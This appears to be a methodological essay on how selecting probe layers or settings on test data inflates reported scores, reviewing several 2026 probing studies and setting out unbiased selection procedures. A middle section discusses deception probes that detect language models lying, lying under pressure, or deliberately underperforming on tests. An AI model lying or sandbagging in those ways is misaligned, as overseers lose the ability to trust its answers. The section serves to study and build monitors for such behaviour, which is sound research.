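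A builder can also use the test split partly, by selecting on the development and test scores together. Varma and Simon criticize the paper that introduced one of the two classifiers they test for choosing the classifier's setting this way. *The random analyst* (2026) gives a formula for such cases, which multiplies the optimism by ρ, the correlation between the score used for selection and the noise in the reported score. ρ is 1 when the builder selects on the test score alone, 0 when they select on an independent development split, and 0.71 when they select on the average score from development and test splits of equal size. In the worked example with independent scores, selecting on that average would reduce the optimism from 0.076 to 0.054, a drop of less than a third.

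It is easy to select on the test split by accident. *lmprobe*, an open-source Python library for training probes on language models, can fit a separate probe at every layer. In the documentation for version 0.10.3, the example under the comment "Find the best layer" calls `best_layer(test_prompts, test_labels)`. A user could pass development data to the same function, but anyone who follows the example as written and then reports the chosen layer's score on those prompts is reporting a test-set winner. The library also has options that select layers while fitting the probe, using only the training prompts.

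### The selection penalty

Researchers can't observe optimism directly, because they don't know any probe's true performance. If they have scored every configuration on both splits, however, they can calculate the selection penalty:

selection penalty = best test score − test score of the configuration chosen on the development split

Suppose a builder compares three layers, with 200 texts in each split. The example includes the true accuracies to show how the calculation works, but the builder wouldn't know them.

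| Layer | True accuracy | Development score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.760 | 0.770 | 0.740 |
| 16 | 0.750 | 0.780 | 0.755 |
| 20 | 0.740 | 0.730 | 0.790 |

The development split selects layer 16, which scores 0.755 on the test split. Layer 20 has the best test score, 0.790, so the penalty is 0.035. In this case the penalty understates the error, because layer 20's test score is 0.050 above its true accuracy. Of the 0.015 difference, 0.010 is there because layer 20's true accuracy is lower than layer 16's, and 0.005 is there because layer 16's test score is also above its true accuracy.

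The luck of the development winner disappears when averaged over many studies, because the builder chose it without using the test texts. With d for the configuration chosen on the development split, this leaves

E[selection penalty] = optimism + E[θ_t − θ_d]

The second term is the average difference in true quality between the test winner and the development winner. If the two splits have the same size and come from the same distribution, selecting on either one gives equally good configurations on average, so the term is zero and the expected penalty equals the optimism. The term is also zero if all the configurations are equally good, but otherwise it is generally nonzero.

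Suppose 96 probe configurations have true accuracies that average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and each is scored on a test split of 200 texts with independent noise. The configuration with the highest test score then scores 0.857 on average, but its true accuracy averages 0.802, so the test score overstates its accuracy by 0.055.

| Development texts | True accuracy of the development winner | Expected selection penalty |
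|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.783 | 0.074 |
| 200 | 0.802 | 0.055 |
| 2,000 | 0.821 | 0.036 |

With 50 development texts, the penalty is larger than the optimism because selecting on such a small split often yields a worse probe. With 2,000, the penalty is smaller than the optimism because selecting on the development split yields better probes than selecting on the test split. The test winner's score is equally inflated in all three rows.

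A difference in distribution can have a similar effect. If the development texts come from another source, the configuration that works best on them may do poorly on the test texts, and the penalty will include that real loss of quality. A large penalty may therefore reflect a poor development split rather than an especially inflated test score.

The penalty can never be negative, because the configuration chosen on the development split is also a candidate for the best test score. It is zero when the same configuration scores best on both splits, and positive when the development choice scores below the test winner. A positive average penalty across several probe datasets is therefore expected even if every configuration is equally good, so only its size is informative.

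## How large has the overstatement been where it was measured?

Measuring the overstatement requires test scores for every candidate, including those not chosen on the development split, and few probe studies report them. In the most complete measurement, which used models of brain signals, choosing the layer on the test split raised the score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In the cleanest comparison on language models, the difference was below 0.02. A study of deception probes reports a much larger gain from picking test-set winners, but only part of that gain is due to luck.

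### Six models of brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) tested five public models pretrained on EEG recordings and one model of their own. They cut the recordings into five-second windows, averaged each layer's activations over all the tokens in a window, and fitted a logistic regression with a fixed regularization penalty, so only the layer was left to choose. They chose it on the development split and also recorded the best test score over all layers to calculate the selection penalty.

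Jeon and colleagues ran the same probes on an untrained copy of each model, with the same architecture but random weights. Testing six models, trained and untrained, on three benchmarks gives 36 cells. The averages below are calculated from the penalties they list for each cell.

| Benchmark | Windows (training / development / test) | People in the test split | Mean penalty, trained | Mean penalty, untrained | Largest penalty |
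|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA: Alzheimer's disease or not | 347 / 157 / 159 | 4 | 0.101 | 0.049 | 0.191 |
| BCI IV 2a: four imagined movements | 2,880 / 1,152 / 1,152 | 2 | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.042 |
| Lee2019: two imagined movements | 2,080 / 520 / 2,600 | Same people as in training | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.041 |

The penalties are differences in AUROC for APAVA and Lee2019 and in accuracy for BCI IV 2a, so the overall mean of 0.034 mixes two measures. The mean also depends heavily on APAVA, which accounts for a third of the cells but about three-quarters of the total penalty. The median penalty is only 0.017, and the penalty was zero in ten cells, where the layers chosen on the two splits were equally good.

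Sampling noise between windows can explain the penalties on the two larger benchmarks, but not those on APAVA. With a dozen equally good layers and independent noise, the optimism formula gives about 0.02 for each of the larger benchmarks, which is more than the average penalty there. If APAVA's 159 test windows were independent and evenly split between the classes, an AUROC of 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.025, and the formula would give an optimism of 0.04. One model, EEGPT, had a penalty of 0.191 on APAVA, which lowers its AUROC from about 0.83 to about 0.64.

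But the windows aren't independent, because all 159 come from four people. Windows from the same person share whatever is unusual about that person's recording, so if a layer works badly for one of the four, about 40 windows can go wrong together. The effective size of the test split is therefore closer to four than to 159.

Judging from the description of the split, the development windows probably come from different people than the test windows. If so, the layer that best separates patients from controls in the development set may really be worse for the four test people, and the penalty includes that loss as well as luck. Jeon and colleagues used a single fixed split for APAVA, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributes. Redrawing the split by person many times would help to separate the two.

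A test split with few subjects doesn't always produce a large penalty. BCI IV 2a has only two people in its test split, but its penalties are small. On that benchmark, no trained model's best layer classified more than 34.3% of the windows correctly, where chance is 25%, so the layers had little room to differ.

The largest penalty for an untrained model was 0.128, on APAVA, so the search can inflate a score even when the model has learned nothing. The average penalty is lower for untrained models than for trained ones, but untrained scores also vary with the random weights drawn. When Jeon and colleagues compared two independent draws of each untrained model, with the layer chosen on development data, the scores differed by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115. The average difference is about the size of the mean penalty, so comparing trained and untrained penalties from a single draw is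 imprecise.

The audit also compared the chosen layer with the model's output layer. Choosing on the test split can never make the chosen layer look worse than the output layer, because the output layer is one of the candidates. With the layer chosen on development data, the result changed in many cells:

- In 9 cells, an intermediate layer looked better under test selection, but the layer chosen on development data scored more than 0.01 below the output layer.
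- In 11 cells, the chosen layer was still better than the output layer by more than 0.01.
- In the remaining 16, the two layers were within about 0.01 of each other.

Four of the nine reversals started from an apparent advantage of less than 0.01, which a careful reader would have ignored, but others started from larger ones. For the model LaBraM on APAVA, an apparent advantage of 0.068 became a deficit of 0.113, so a claim that information peaks in the middle of that model would have depended on the choice of split.

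The researchers' own model has the largest surviving advantage, on Lee2019, where an early stage scored about 0.71 and the output layer scored 0.51. The early peak is real, because the gap is far too large to be selection noise on 2,600 windows and the same stage scored highest on both splits. However, the untrained copy has nearly the same advantage (0.183 compared with 0.202), so the peak comes from the architecture rather than from training.

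Jeon and colleagues describe the work as exploratory. They had used Lee2019 while developing their own model, and they had already seen their first results when they adopted the rule of choosing layers on development data. These facts weaken some of their conclusions about the models more than they weaken the penalties, which are simple differences between scores on fixed splits.

### Layer sweeps in language models

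Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of choosing a layer. They probed 16 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter. They used eleven tasks with about 800 examples each, and 12 candidate layers per model, evenly spaced from the token embedding to the last layer.

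They divided the examples into three folds, keeping all examples of the same word in one fold. To score fold 1, they chose the layer with the best average accuracy on folds 2 and 3, then recorded that layer's accuracy on fold 1. They did the same for the other folds and averaged the three results. For comparison, they took the highest accuracy that any single layer reached over all three folds. A builder who looked at the test scores would report this number.

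The second number was higher by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Both numbers come from the same probes and examples, so a difference in difficulty between splits can't explain the gap. The size of the gap is also plausible, because at an accuracy of 0.8 with 800 examples, the formula gives at most 0.023 for 12 equally good layers, and less if their scores are correlated.

These gaps are averages over the 16 models, so the gap in a single model could be larger. The selection was also not fully nested. The probe scored on fold 2 was trained partly on fold 1, so fold 1 had some influence on the choice of layer for its own test. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this and did not run the nested version. It's hard to say whether this overlap made the measured gap too small or too large.

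They were particularly worried about selection because their main claim is that one of the signals grows with model size. In preliminary runs they had probed every fourth layer and taken the maximum score. This gave deeper models more chances of a lucky score, which could have produced a false trend with size. Giving every model 12 candidate layers removes that advantage. They also decided in advance to restate their preliminary results if the gap exceeded 0.03 and rose clearly with depth. The gap stayed within 0.03 and did not rise clearly with depth, and in most tasks it was slightly smaller in deeper models.

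Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, uses probes to predict how badly a language model will predict the next token. He scores them with a partial rank correlation that controls for the model's own confidence. A score of zero means the probe adds nothing beyond that confidence, and typical scores are between 0.2 and 0.3 in models that retain this extra signal.

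One researcher used the development split to score the layers with one random seed, keep about five finalists, and choose among them using seven new seeds each. He then scored the chosen layer on a separate test split with three more seeds. Across 12 models, the development and test scores differed by 4.3% on average. The largest difference was 14.1%, in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where the score fell from 0.275 on the development split to 0.236 on the test split.

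These percentages compare one layer's scores on the development and test splits. They are evidence about how optimistic a development score is, but other sources of variation also affect them. Calculating a selection penalty would also require the test scores of the layers that were not selected. The 4.3% is an average of absolute differences, so it would be above zero even without any bias. The test score was lower in 9 of the 12 models, as expected if selection inflated the development scores. But if higher and lower test scores were equally likely, 9 or more of the 12 would be lower by chance about 7% of the time, and all 12 models share the same test texts, which may be harder.

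The difference in the number of seeds also matters. Carmichael took groups of three from his seven development seeds, and their results varied by about as much as the 0.039 gap in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The three best layers in each model differed by less than 0.015. Only noise that differs between layers can change which one wins, so choosing among scores this close can inflate the result only a little. The gap is probably mostly due to the seeds and the texts.

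### A test that left out the maximum

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that selection caused no optimistic bias. The study used probes to tell correct from incorrect answers in 11 language models. Before fitting a classifier, the researchers compressed the activations to a few dimensions with partial least squares, which finds the directions most closely related to the labels. The number of dimensions is therefore another probe setting.

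They checked for bias with nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop chooses the setting and an outer loop scores the result on data the inner loop never used. The inner loop chose among ten numbers of dimensions from 1 to 16, and they compared the result with ordinary cross-validation at a fixed 8 dimensions. The fixed setting scored 0.005 higher in Qwen2-7B and 0.026 lower in GPT-2-Large, and they concluded that choosing settings does not inflate their results.

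That comparison can't show how much picking the best setting inflates a score, because the score at a fixed 8 dimensions was not picked as the best of several. The −0.026 shows only that 8 dimensions is a poor setting for GPT-2-Large. A proper test would compare the nested score with the highest ordinary score over all ten settings.

Cho and colleagues publish ordinary scores for 1, 5 and 8 dimensions elsewhere in the paper, which allows a rough version of that test.

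| Model | Nested cross-validation | Fixed at 8 dimensions | Best of 1, 5 and 8 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.905 | 0.910 | 0.916 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.788 | 0.761 | 0.786 |

Measured against the best of the three, the bias is 0.011 in Qwen2-7B and −0.002 in GPT-2-Large. The best of all ten settings could be higher but not lower. Both differences are small compared with the standard deviation across folds, which is 0.04 to 0.05. Selecting the number of dimensions probably did little harm in this study, but two models and one inadequate baseline aren't enough to rule it out.

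The check also seems to have left out the layer. The paper's main text says that the inner loop chose both the layer and the number of dimensions, but the detailed protocol lists only dimensions. The headline AUROCs, from 0.80 to 0.97, are for each model's "optimal" layer. If those layers were chosen using the same cross-validation scores, they are maxima too. The bias would still be modest. With 817 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, an AUROC of 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.006, and picking the best of 28 equally good layers with independent noise would inflate it by about 0.012.

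### One deception probe, or the best one for each dataset

Some searches cover more than layers. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (ICML), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared probes trained with different instructions to find out whether one probe can detect every kind of deception.

Their probes use a method from earlier work. A language model receives a system prompt instructing it to be honest or to deceive, followed by a factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, that is the same in both cases. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true. They used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to generate 57 pairs of system prompts. Sixteen pairs each target one kind of deception, such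 as bluffing, concealment or telling a white lie. Seven target harmless behaviours such as joking, and 34 vary the wording of a general instruction to be honest or dishonest.

The probes were tested on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers from Gemma 2 9B. The datasets range from 54 to 1,136 examples. Some involve role-play, some involve pressure to lie, and one involves deliberately doing badly on a test.

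| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with the instructions from earlier work | 0.689 | |
| One probe for all datasets, chosen on held-out examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| The best of the targeted probes on each dataset, chosen after scoring | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The last row consists of ten test-set winners. Natarajan and colleagues say so and call it an oracle, meaning that the choice relies on knowledge a real user wouldn't have. They interpret the difference between the two gains as evidence that there are distinct kinds of deception that need different probes.

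The two gains differ in more than the use of test data. The first comes from a single probe used on all ten datasets, while the second allows a new probe for each. The single probe was also chosen on a development split of only 50 examples from each of three datasets. The other seven datasets had no influence on the choice, including all five from MASK, a benchmark of lying under pressure. (One of the three, AI Liar, is listed with 54 examples in total. If that count includes the 50 held out, only four were left for testing.) The gap of 0.076 between the two gains therefore combines luck, real differences between kinds of deception, and the limits of a small and narrow development split.

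Luck alone could produce an AUROC gain of perhaps 0.03 to 0.07 when the best of the 16 targeted probes is compared with the baseline on a dataset of about 200 examples. This rough estimate assumes that the baseline and the probes are all equally good, with AUROCs near 0.7 and standard errors of about 0.04. If their scores were independent, the best probe would beat the baseline by 0.067 on average. The probes' outputs are in fact correlated, at about 0.85 within one group of six probes and about 0.53 within another. If every pair of AUROCs had a correlation of 0.85, the expected gain would fall to 0.026.

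Three datasets gained 0.323, 0.162 and 0.139, well above that range, and together account for 58% of the total gain. The other seven gained 0.065 on average, so luck could account for much of their improvement. One of those seven had little room to improve, with a baseline score of 0.984 and a winning score of 0.985.

The largest gain was on MASK's questions about known facts, where the baseline had an AUROC of 0.374, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The winning probe, trained on instructions about giving convenient answers, scored 0.697. That is a real improvement, but random guessing would have gained 0.126 over the same baseline.

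Natarajan and colleagues ran two further experiments to separate real differences from luck. In one, they split each dataset in half, chose the best targeted probe on one half, and checked its rank on the other. Over ten random splits of each dataset, the chosen probe ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% expected by chance. This is strong evidence that the probes differ in quality, but in more than half of the cases a different probe ranked first on the second half.

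Stability varied a lot between datasets. On the known-facts questions, the same probe won in nine of ten splits, which supports the large gain there. A related MASK dataset, where the model has to repeat and defend its lie, had the second-largest gain, but its probe ranking was barely stable, with a rank correlation of only 0.20 between the two halves. Its gain could still be mostly real if nearly all the targeted probes beat the baseline by similar amounts, but then it wouldn't be evidence that this dataset needs one particular probe. The paper reports only ranks for this experiment, not the AUROC of each chosen probe on the second half, which would have directly estimated how much of the 0.108 survives.

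The other experiment avoided selection by fixing the probe for each of the 16 kinds of deception before any scoring. For each kind, the researchers generated a synthetic dataset by instructing the model either to deceive in that way or not to. The matched probe beat the baseline on 12 of the 16 datasets and ranked among the top three probes on 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Matching the probe to the kind of deception therefore helps, at least when the kind is known.

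The synthetic experiment doesn't show that a user could reach the gain of 0.108 by choosing in advance, although the paper suggests it does. The experiment used different data, and its results are counts and ranks, with no average gain to compare. In the synthetic data, the deception also came from instructions, as in the probes' training, while some of the real datasets involve pressure or incentives. On several synthetic datasets, many of the probes did well, not only the matched one. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that part of what the probes detect may be a signal common to all deception.

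The evidence suggests that some kinds of deception need different probes, most clearly lies about known facts, but that 0.108 overestimates what a user would gain by picking the right probe beforehand. The true gain could be well above 0.032, because that figure came from a single probe and a weak development split.

There is also a practical objection to the oracle. Finding the best probe for a dataset requires labelled examples from it, and someone with those labels could train on them instead. Probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. (Such probes may rely on quirks of one dataset, so they may not work elsewhere.)

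### How little the layer mattered in the deception study

Natarajan and colleagues focused on the system prompt because of an earlier experiment with 2,000 probes. In that experiment, they varied the system prompt, the training facts, the layer and the tokens used for training, then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each explained.

| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
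| System prompt | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token selection | 0.6% | 0.3% |

For Gemma, none of the four factors alone explains the remaining 23.6% of the variance, which includes their interactions and noise. The results suggest that people building this kind of probe should spend more effort on the prompts than on the layer. They also suggest that carelessly picking a test-set winner could do the most harm in the search over prompts, because most of the candidates are there.

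The layer's small share depends on which layers the study included. In Gemma it tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, which lie between about the middle and three-quarters of the network's depth. Sadeghi and Becker found that in other models scores barely change across this range, and that the large losses occur in earlier layers. Including an early layer, such as layer 4, would probably have made the share larger.

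The same applies to token selection, where the five options were the first five tokens of the response, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, and the chat formatting tokens. None was a single last token, so the 0.6% doesn't conflict with the large effects of the readout in hallucination detection. The prompts covered a much wider range than either, from white lies to forgery, and a factor that varies more will usually explain more of the variance.

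### When the gap is small and when it is large

The number of independent cases in the test split seems to matter most. In the EEG audit, the same models' average penalty was about five times larger on APAVA, which had 159 windows from four people, than on the two benchmarks with more than a thousand windows. Counting windows overstates the number of independent cases, and counting answers can do the same with text. A test split of 1,000 answers to 20 questions may have an effective size closer to 20 than to 1,000 if the answers to a question share its difficulty. Acharya and colleagues kept each word in one fold so that it never appeared in both training and test data, and most of their tasks used more than 400 different words.

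The size of the overstatement also depends on how similar the candidates are. Neighbouring layers probably agree on most texts, while the deception probes were trained on different instructions and some of them often disagreed. The average of 0.797 also uses the best deception probe on each of ten datasets, chosen separately. Luck in each choice raises the score, so averaging over datasets doesn't cancel it.

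For a layer sweep on several hundred varied texts, the measurements suggest an overstatement of around 0.01 to 0.02. With a few dozen test cases, or many cases from only a few sources, it could be 0.05 or more. A mismatch between the development and test data can increase the overstatement further.

These searches were all small, comparing about a dozen layers, ten settings for the number of dimensions or 16 sets of instructions. None measured the overstatement from a joint search over layers, readouts and regularisation strengths. For 480 equally good configurations, the formula gives nearly twice the optimism that it gives for 12 at the same correlation. The actual increase could be greater, because changing the readout probably makes the probes agree less.

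## How is the choice made properly on development data?

A builder can compare hundreds of configurations without inflating the reported score, as long as the comparison never touches the test split. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Split the labelled data by source item, so that all texts from one question, story or document land in the same split.
2. List the layers, readouts and probe settings to compare, and name the score that will rank them.
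3. Fit each probe, and any scaling of the activations, on the training split.
4. Score every configuration on the development split.
5. Take the highest score, and settle ties by a rule written beforehand.
6. Freeze the chosen configuration.
7. Score it on the test split once, and report that number.

### The steps in practice

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, followed nearly this procedure. They had four language models write 500 stories each and trained probes to predict the kind of event that would come next from the activations at the end of the previous event. They split each model's stories into 300 for training, 100 for development and 100 for testing. Stories averaged 9 to 13 events, depending on the model, and they kept all of a story's events in the same split because those events share characters and a plot.

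The source item is sometimes less obvious. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* creates false claims by altering true ones, so the claim that Paris is the capital of France belongs in the same split as the claim that Berlin is. In *READER*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell which of 100 language models had written a response, and kept all 100 responses to a prompt in the same split.

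The ranking score used in step 2 can change which layer is selected. To choose a layer for predicting events, Jung and colleagues averaged the score over all event types and distances into the future, which selected layer 22 of 64 in the model OLMo and layer 36 of 60 in Gemma. For steering, they used only the score for predicting whether the next event would change a relationship between characters, which selected layer 27 in OLMo and layer 41 in Gemma. Each score suits its purpose, but a builder who hasn't named the score in advance can switch to whichever one favours the layer they prefer.

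The list of configurations can still grow during the search. If the best value of a setting is the largest or smallest one tried, a better value may lie outside the list. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tuned four kinds of deception probe in *Telling FIBS*, and all four did best at the highest learning rate tried. They could legitimately have added higher rates at that point, because only development scores would have prompted the change.

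For step 3, Jung and colleagues standardized each activation dimension using its mean and standard deviation on the training data, then used the same values for the other two splits. Computing these values on all the data would let the test texts influence the probe, even without their labels.

Researchers differ on whether to refit the probe after choosing it. Jung and colleagues kept the weights from the training split, while Liu and colleagues refitted the probe at the selected layer on all the data outside the test fold. Refitting gives the probe more examples, but the regularisation strength was tuned for a smaller training set. Neither approach uses the test data to choose or fit the probe, so neither inflates the test score.

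Freezing should cover every setting, including regularisation strength. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* chose a regularisation strength of α = 0.0001 by tuning on a Llama model. It also found that the training that turns a base model into a chat model separates sycophantic lies from other falsehoods. The paper discloses that, in two pairs of Qwen models, this effect appears only with α = 1. The finding is therefore less secure for Qwen than for Llama.

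### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A builder wants a probe that separates true from false statements and considers four layers and two readouts, which makes eight configurations. The development and test splits each contain 100 true and 100 false statements. All scores are AUROCs.

| Layer | Development, last prompt token | Development, mean pooling | Test, last prompt token | Test, mean pooling |
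|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 24 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 32 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The probe on the last prompt token at layer 24 has the highest development score, 0.83. It scores 0.79 on the test split, so the builder reports 0.79. A builder who instead reported the best of all eight test scores would report 0.84, from mean pooling at layer 16. The selection penalty is the difference between these two test scores, 0.05.

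The development score of 0.83 is also inflated, because it is the highest of eight noisy scores. The eight configurations average 0.7825 on both splits, so the test statements are no harder overall. We would expect the drop from 0.83 to 0.79 if the chosen configuration was partly lucky on the development split.

Mean pooling at layer 16 may be the better probe, since it came a close second on the development split. But switching to it after seeing the test scores would mean selecting on the test split, and 0.84 would no longer be an unbiased estimate of its performance. The builder can avoid this by computing only one of the eight test scores, the one for the probe chosen on the development split.

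A full report would give the 0.79 with its standard error (about 0.03 here), the chosen layer and readout, and the number of configurations compared.

### Ties and near-ties

Published tie rules mostly cover exact ties. Jung and colleagues take the earlier layer and the larger regularisation penalty. Liu and colleagues compare scores at full numerical precision and give exact ties to the earlier layer. Bajwa and Poesio also take the earliest of the best layers. Choosing the earlier layer lets a monitor produce its score before the model has finished computing the later layers.

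How often a tie-breaking rule matters depends on the score. Accuracy on 200 texts moves in steps of 0.005, so exact ties between neighbouring layers are common. AUROC on 100 positive and 100 negative examples compares 10,000 pairs, so it moves in steps of about 0.0001. Exact ties are therefore rare, and the choice of layer then depends on differences far smaller than the noise.

A common rule in statistics is to take the simplest candidate within one standard error of the best. For probes, "simplest" could mean the earliest layer. In the worked example, the standard error of the top development score is about 0.029, so three configurations qualify: both readouts at layer 24 and mean pooling at layer 16. Choosing the earliest layer gives mean pooling at layer 16, which scores 0.84 on the test split.

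A builder can honestly report 0.84 only if they wrote this rule down before seeing the test scores. Adopting it afterward would mean reporting a test-set winner, even though the probe and the score would be the same.

### How large the development split must be

The number of development texts needed depends on how small a difference the builder wants to detect. Suppose two configurations differ in true accuracy by g, and exactly one of them is right on a share d of the texts. The measured difference on n texts then has a standard error of √((d − g²)/n). Choosing the better configuration with 95% probability requires

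n ≈ 2.7 · (d − g²)/g²

| True gap in accuracy | Texts needed if exactly one is right on 10% | Texts needed if exactly one is right on 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 110 | 320 |
| 0.02 | 670 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 2,700 | 8,100 |

These counts assume independent texts. Halving the gap between two layers' scores roughly quadruples the number of texts needed to tell them apart, so finding the single best layer can take thousands of texts when scores vary little across layers.

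Someone who only wants a good probe rarely needs enough texts to tell apart two configurations that differ by 0.01, because picking the worse one lowers the score by only 0.01. A few hundred independent texts are enough to reject a layer or readout that is clearly worse, though showing which layer is best takes far more evidence. A development split that is too small leads to a worse probe on average, but it doesn't inflate the test score.

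Averaging several scores can make a development split effectively smaller when some of the scores come from few examples. Jung and colleagues ranked layers for event prediction by averaging scores over every distance into the future with equal weight, up to 18 events ahead in one model. Only 5 to 12 stories in the test split were long enough to reach the furthest distance, and the development split is the same size as the test split. The scores for distant events were therefore very noisy but counted as much as the score for the next event. Weighting distances by the number of stories would probably have made the choice of layer more stable.

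Texts in the development split also can't be used for training or testing. Hollinsworth and colleagues had 163,016 labelled transcripts, so they could easily set aside 5,000 for development, none of which shared a source prompt with the training data. When a dataset has only a few hundred items, dividing it three ways leaves each split too small.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation solves this by using the same items to choose the probe's settings in some rounds and to test the probe in others. Di Cicco used it to choose among layers 29 to 36 and five regularisation strengths in his study of code correctness, which had 444 programming tasks.

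The outer loop randomly sets aside 20% of the tasks, about 89, as a test fold. The inner loop uses only the remaining 355 or so. It scores each of the 40 configurations by five-fold cross-validation and picks the one with the best average. Di Cicco then refits the chosen configuration on all of the roughly 355 tasks and scores it once on the test fold. He repeats this for 50 random outer splits, which takes about 10,000 small fits.

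The average AUROC over the 50 test folds was 0.881. The selected layer changed from split to split.

| Layer | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times selected | 13 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Layer 30 was the most common choice but won in only 16 of the 50 splits. The 0.881 therefore estimates how well a probe will do if someone runs this search on about 355 tasks and uses whichever layer it selects, not how well layer 30 does. To get one probe for use, a builder would run the inner search on all 444 tasks. The 0.881 would still be a fair estimate for that probe, perhaps slightly low because the final probe has more training data.

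The varying layer choices did little harm because the layers perform almost equally well. In a separate sweep, their cross-validated AUROCs ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878. Picking the highest would barely have inflated the result, so in this study nested cross-validation mainly confirms that selection was not a problem.

The reported 95% interval of ±0.008 is too narrow to describe the uncertainty on new tasks. It measures how much the average varies across random splits, but all 50 splits reuse the same 444 tasks, and each task appears in about ten test folds. An AUROC of 0.881 measured once on 444 separate tasks, 178 of them passed, would have a standard error of about 0.017, or a 95% interval of roughly ±0.03.

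Nested cross-validation also can't correct a poor list of candidates. Di Cicco decided in advance to search only the last eight layers, because earlier work had found that high-level properties become easier to read with depth. The two earliest candidates won 29 of the 50 splits, so an even earlier layer might have done as well or better.

Comparisons between methods are fairest when each method goes through the same procedure. Di Cicco did this with a baseline that uses only prompt length, tuning its regularisation inside each outer split. The baseline scored 0.657, so prompt length alone can't explain most of the probe's performance.

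Nested cross-validation can also split the data by source item. Liu and colleagues divided their 500 prompts into five outer folds of 100. For each outer fold, they split the other 400 prompts into four inner folds and used these to choose among all the layers. All responses to a prompt stayed together in both loops. Unlike random splits, this scheme scores each response exactly once. It takes 645 fits for a 32-layer model.

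### Searching one choice at a time

A joint search tries every combination of layer, readout and setting. A staged search tunes one choice, fixes it or keeps a shortlist, and then tunes the next. In the worked example, a builder who starts with mean pooling would select layer 16, compare the two readouts there, and keep mean pooling, with a development score of 0.82. Starting with the last prompt token leads to layer 24 and a score of 0.83, the same result as the joint search. A staged search can therefore miss the best combination, as it could have in Nemotron3-49B.

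Keeping a shortlist of layers reduces this risk, as in the search behind *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* described earlier. On the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers first tested every fifth layer using logistic regression, mean pooling and α = 1. They then compared classifiers and readouts on the five best layers, and tried six regularisation strengths on the best combination, logistic regression with mean pooling at layer 33. This required about 67 settings (leaving aside whether to rescale the activations), compared with 864 for the full grid.

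Regularisation was tuned last, so the first stage could have eliminated a layer that would have done well with a different α. Tuning the penalty improved Rathmayr and colleagues' probes by 0.05 to 0.10, which suggests that this is a real possibility. Tuning α at every layer from the start would have increased the first stage sixfold, to 96 settings, still far fewer than 864.

The larger weakness is the data used for tuning. The dataset covers five kinds of truth, including definitions, empirical facts and ethical judgements. The search ranked configurations by how well a probe trained on one kind worked on the others, and the main results include the same measure on the same five kinds. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation to keep training and scoring data apart, but they describe no separate development split. The reported transfer therefore comes from a configuration chosen to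 maximise it.

The inflation is probably small. Four of the kinds have about 1,200 claims each and the fifth has 4,000, and some of the transfer scores are as high as 0.99, so luck is unlikely to have added much. The scores on sycophantic lies and older honesty benchmarks are not inflated this way, because those datasets were not used in tuning. Holding back a fifth of the claims of each kind for the final scores would have removed the doubt about the other scores.

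### Fixing the depth in advance

The simplest alternative is to fix the layer in advance instead of searching for one. Sadeghi and Becker's fixed depth of about 0.44 scored only 0.006 below the best layer on one of their tasks in Llama. Fixing the layer leaves the development data for other choices and keeps layer selection from inflating the score. But the fixed layer may be a bad one. For example, a last-token probe at a fixed middle depth would have missed the signal in Nemotron3-49B.

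A builder can also choose the layer using a different label from the one under study. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied long mathematical solutions that end in a wrong answer. They selected layers 23 and 24 by how well a probe could predict whether the final answer was correct. They then used those layers to test whether probes can distinguish kinds of failure and find the step after which the model could no longer recover.

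Choosing the layers this way can't tune them to the labels for failure type or failing step. But the best layers for predicting a wrong answer may not be the best for finding the failing step. No single probe found that step more accurately than a rule based only on the solution's length. Subhnil and colleagues limit this negative result to the layers and probe designs they tested.

A probe's training settings sometimes carry over from one model to another. Hollinsworth and colleagues tuned the settings for four kinds of probe on one large model and reused them on others. When they repeated the search on two of those models, the reused settings ranked first or second in seven of eight cases. In the eighth, they ranked sixth of 32, with a development AUROC of 0.917 instead of 0.946.

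### Averaging probes from several layers

A builder can train a probe at each of several layers and average their outputs instead of choosing one layer. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this with six layers, fixed in advance between 30% and 90% of each model's depth. They included a layer only if its probe's training loss was below 0.6. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69, so the rule removes only layers where the probe has learned almost nothing. In their final probes, all six layers passed. The rule uses only the training loss, so choosing the layers needs no development data.

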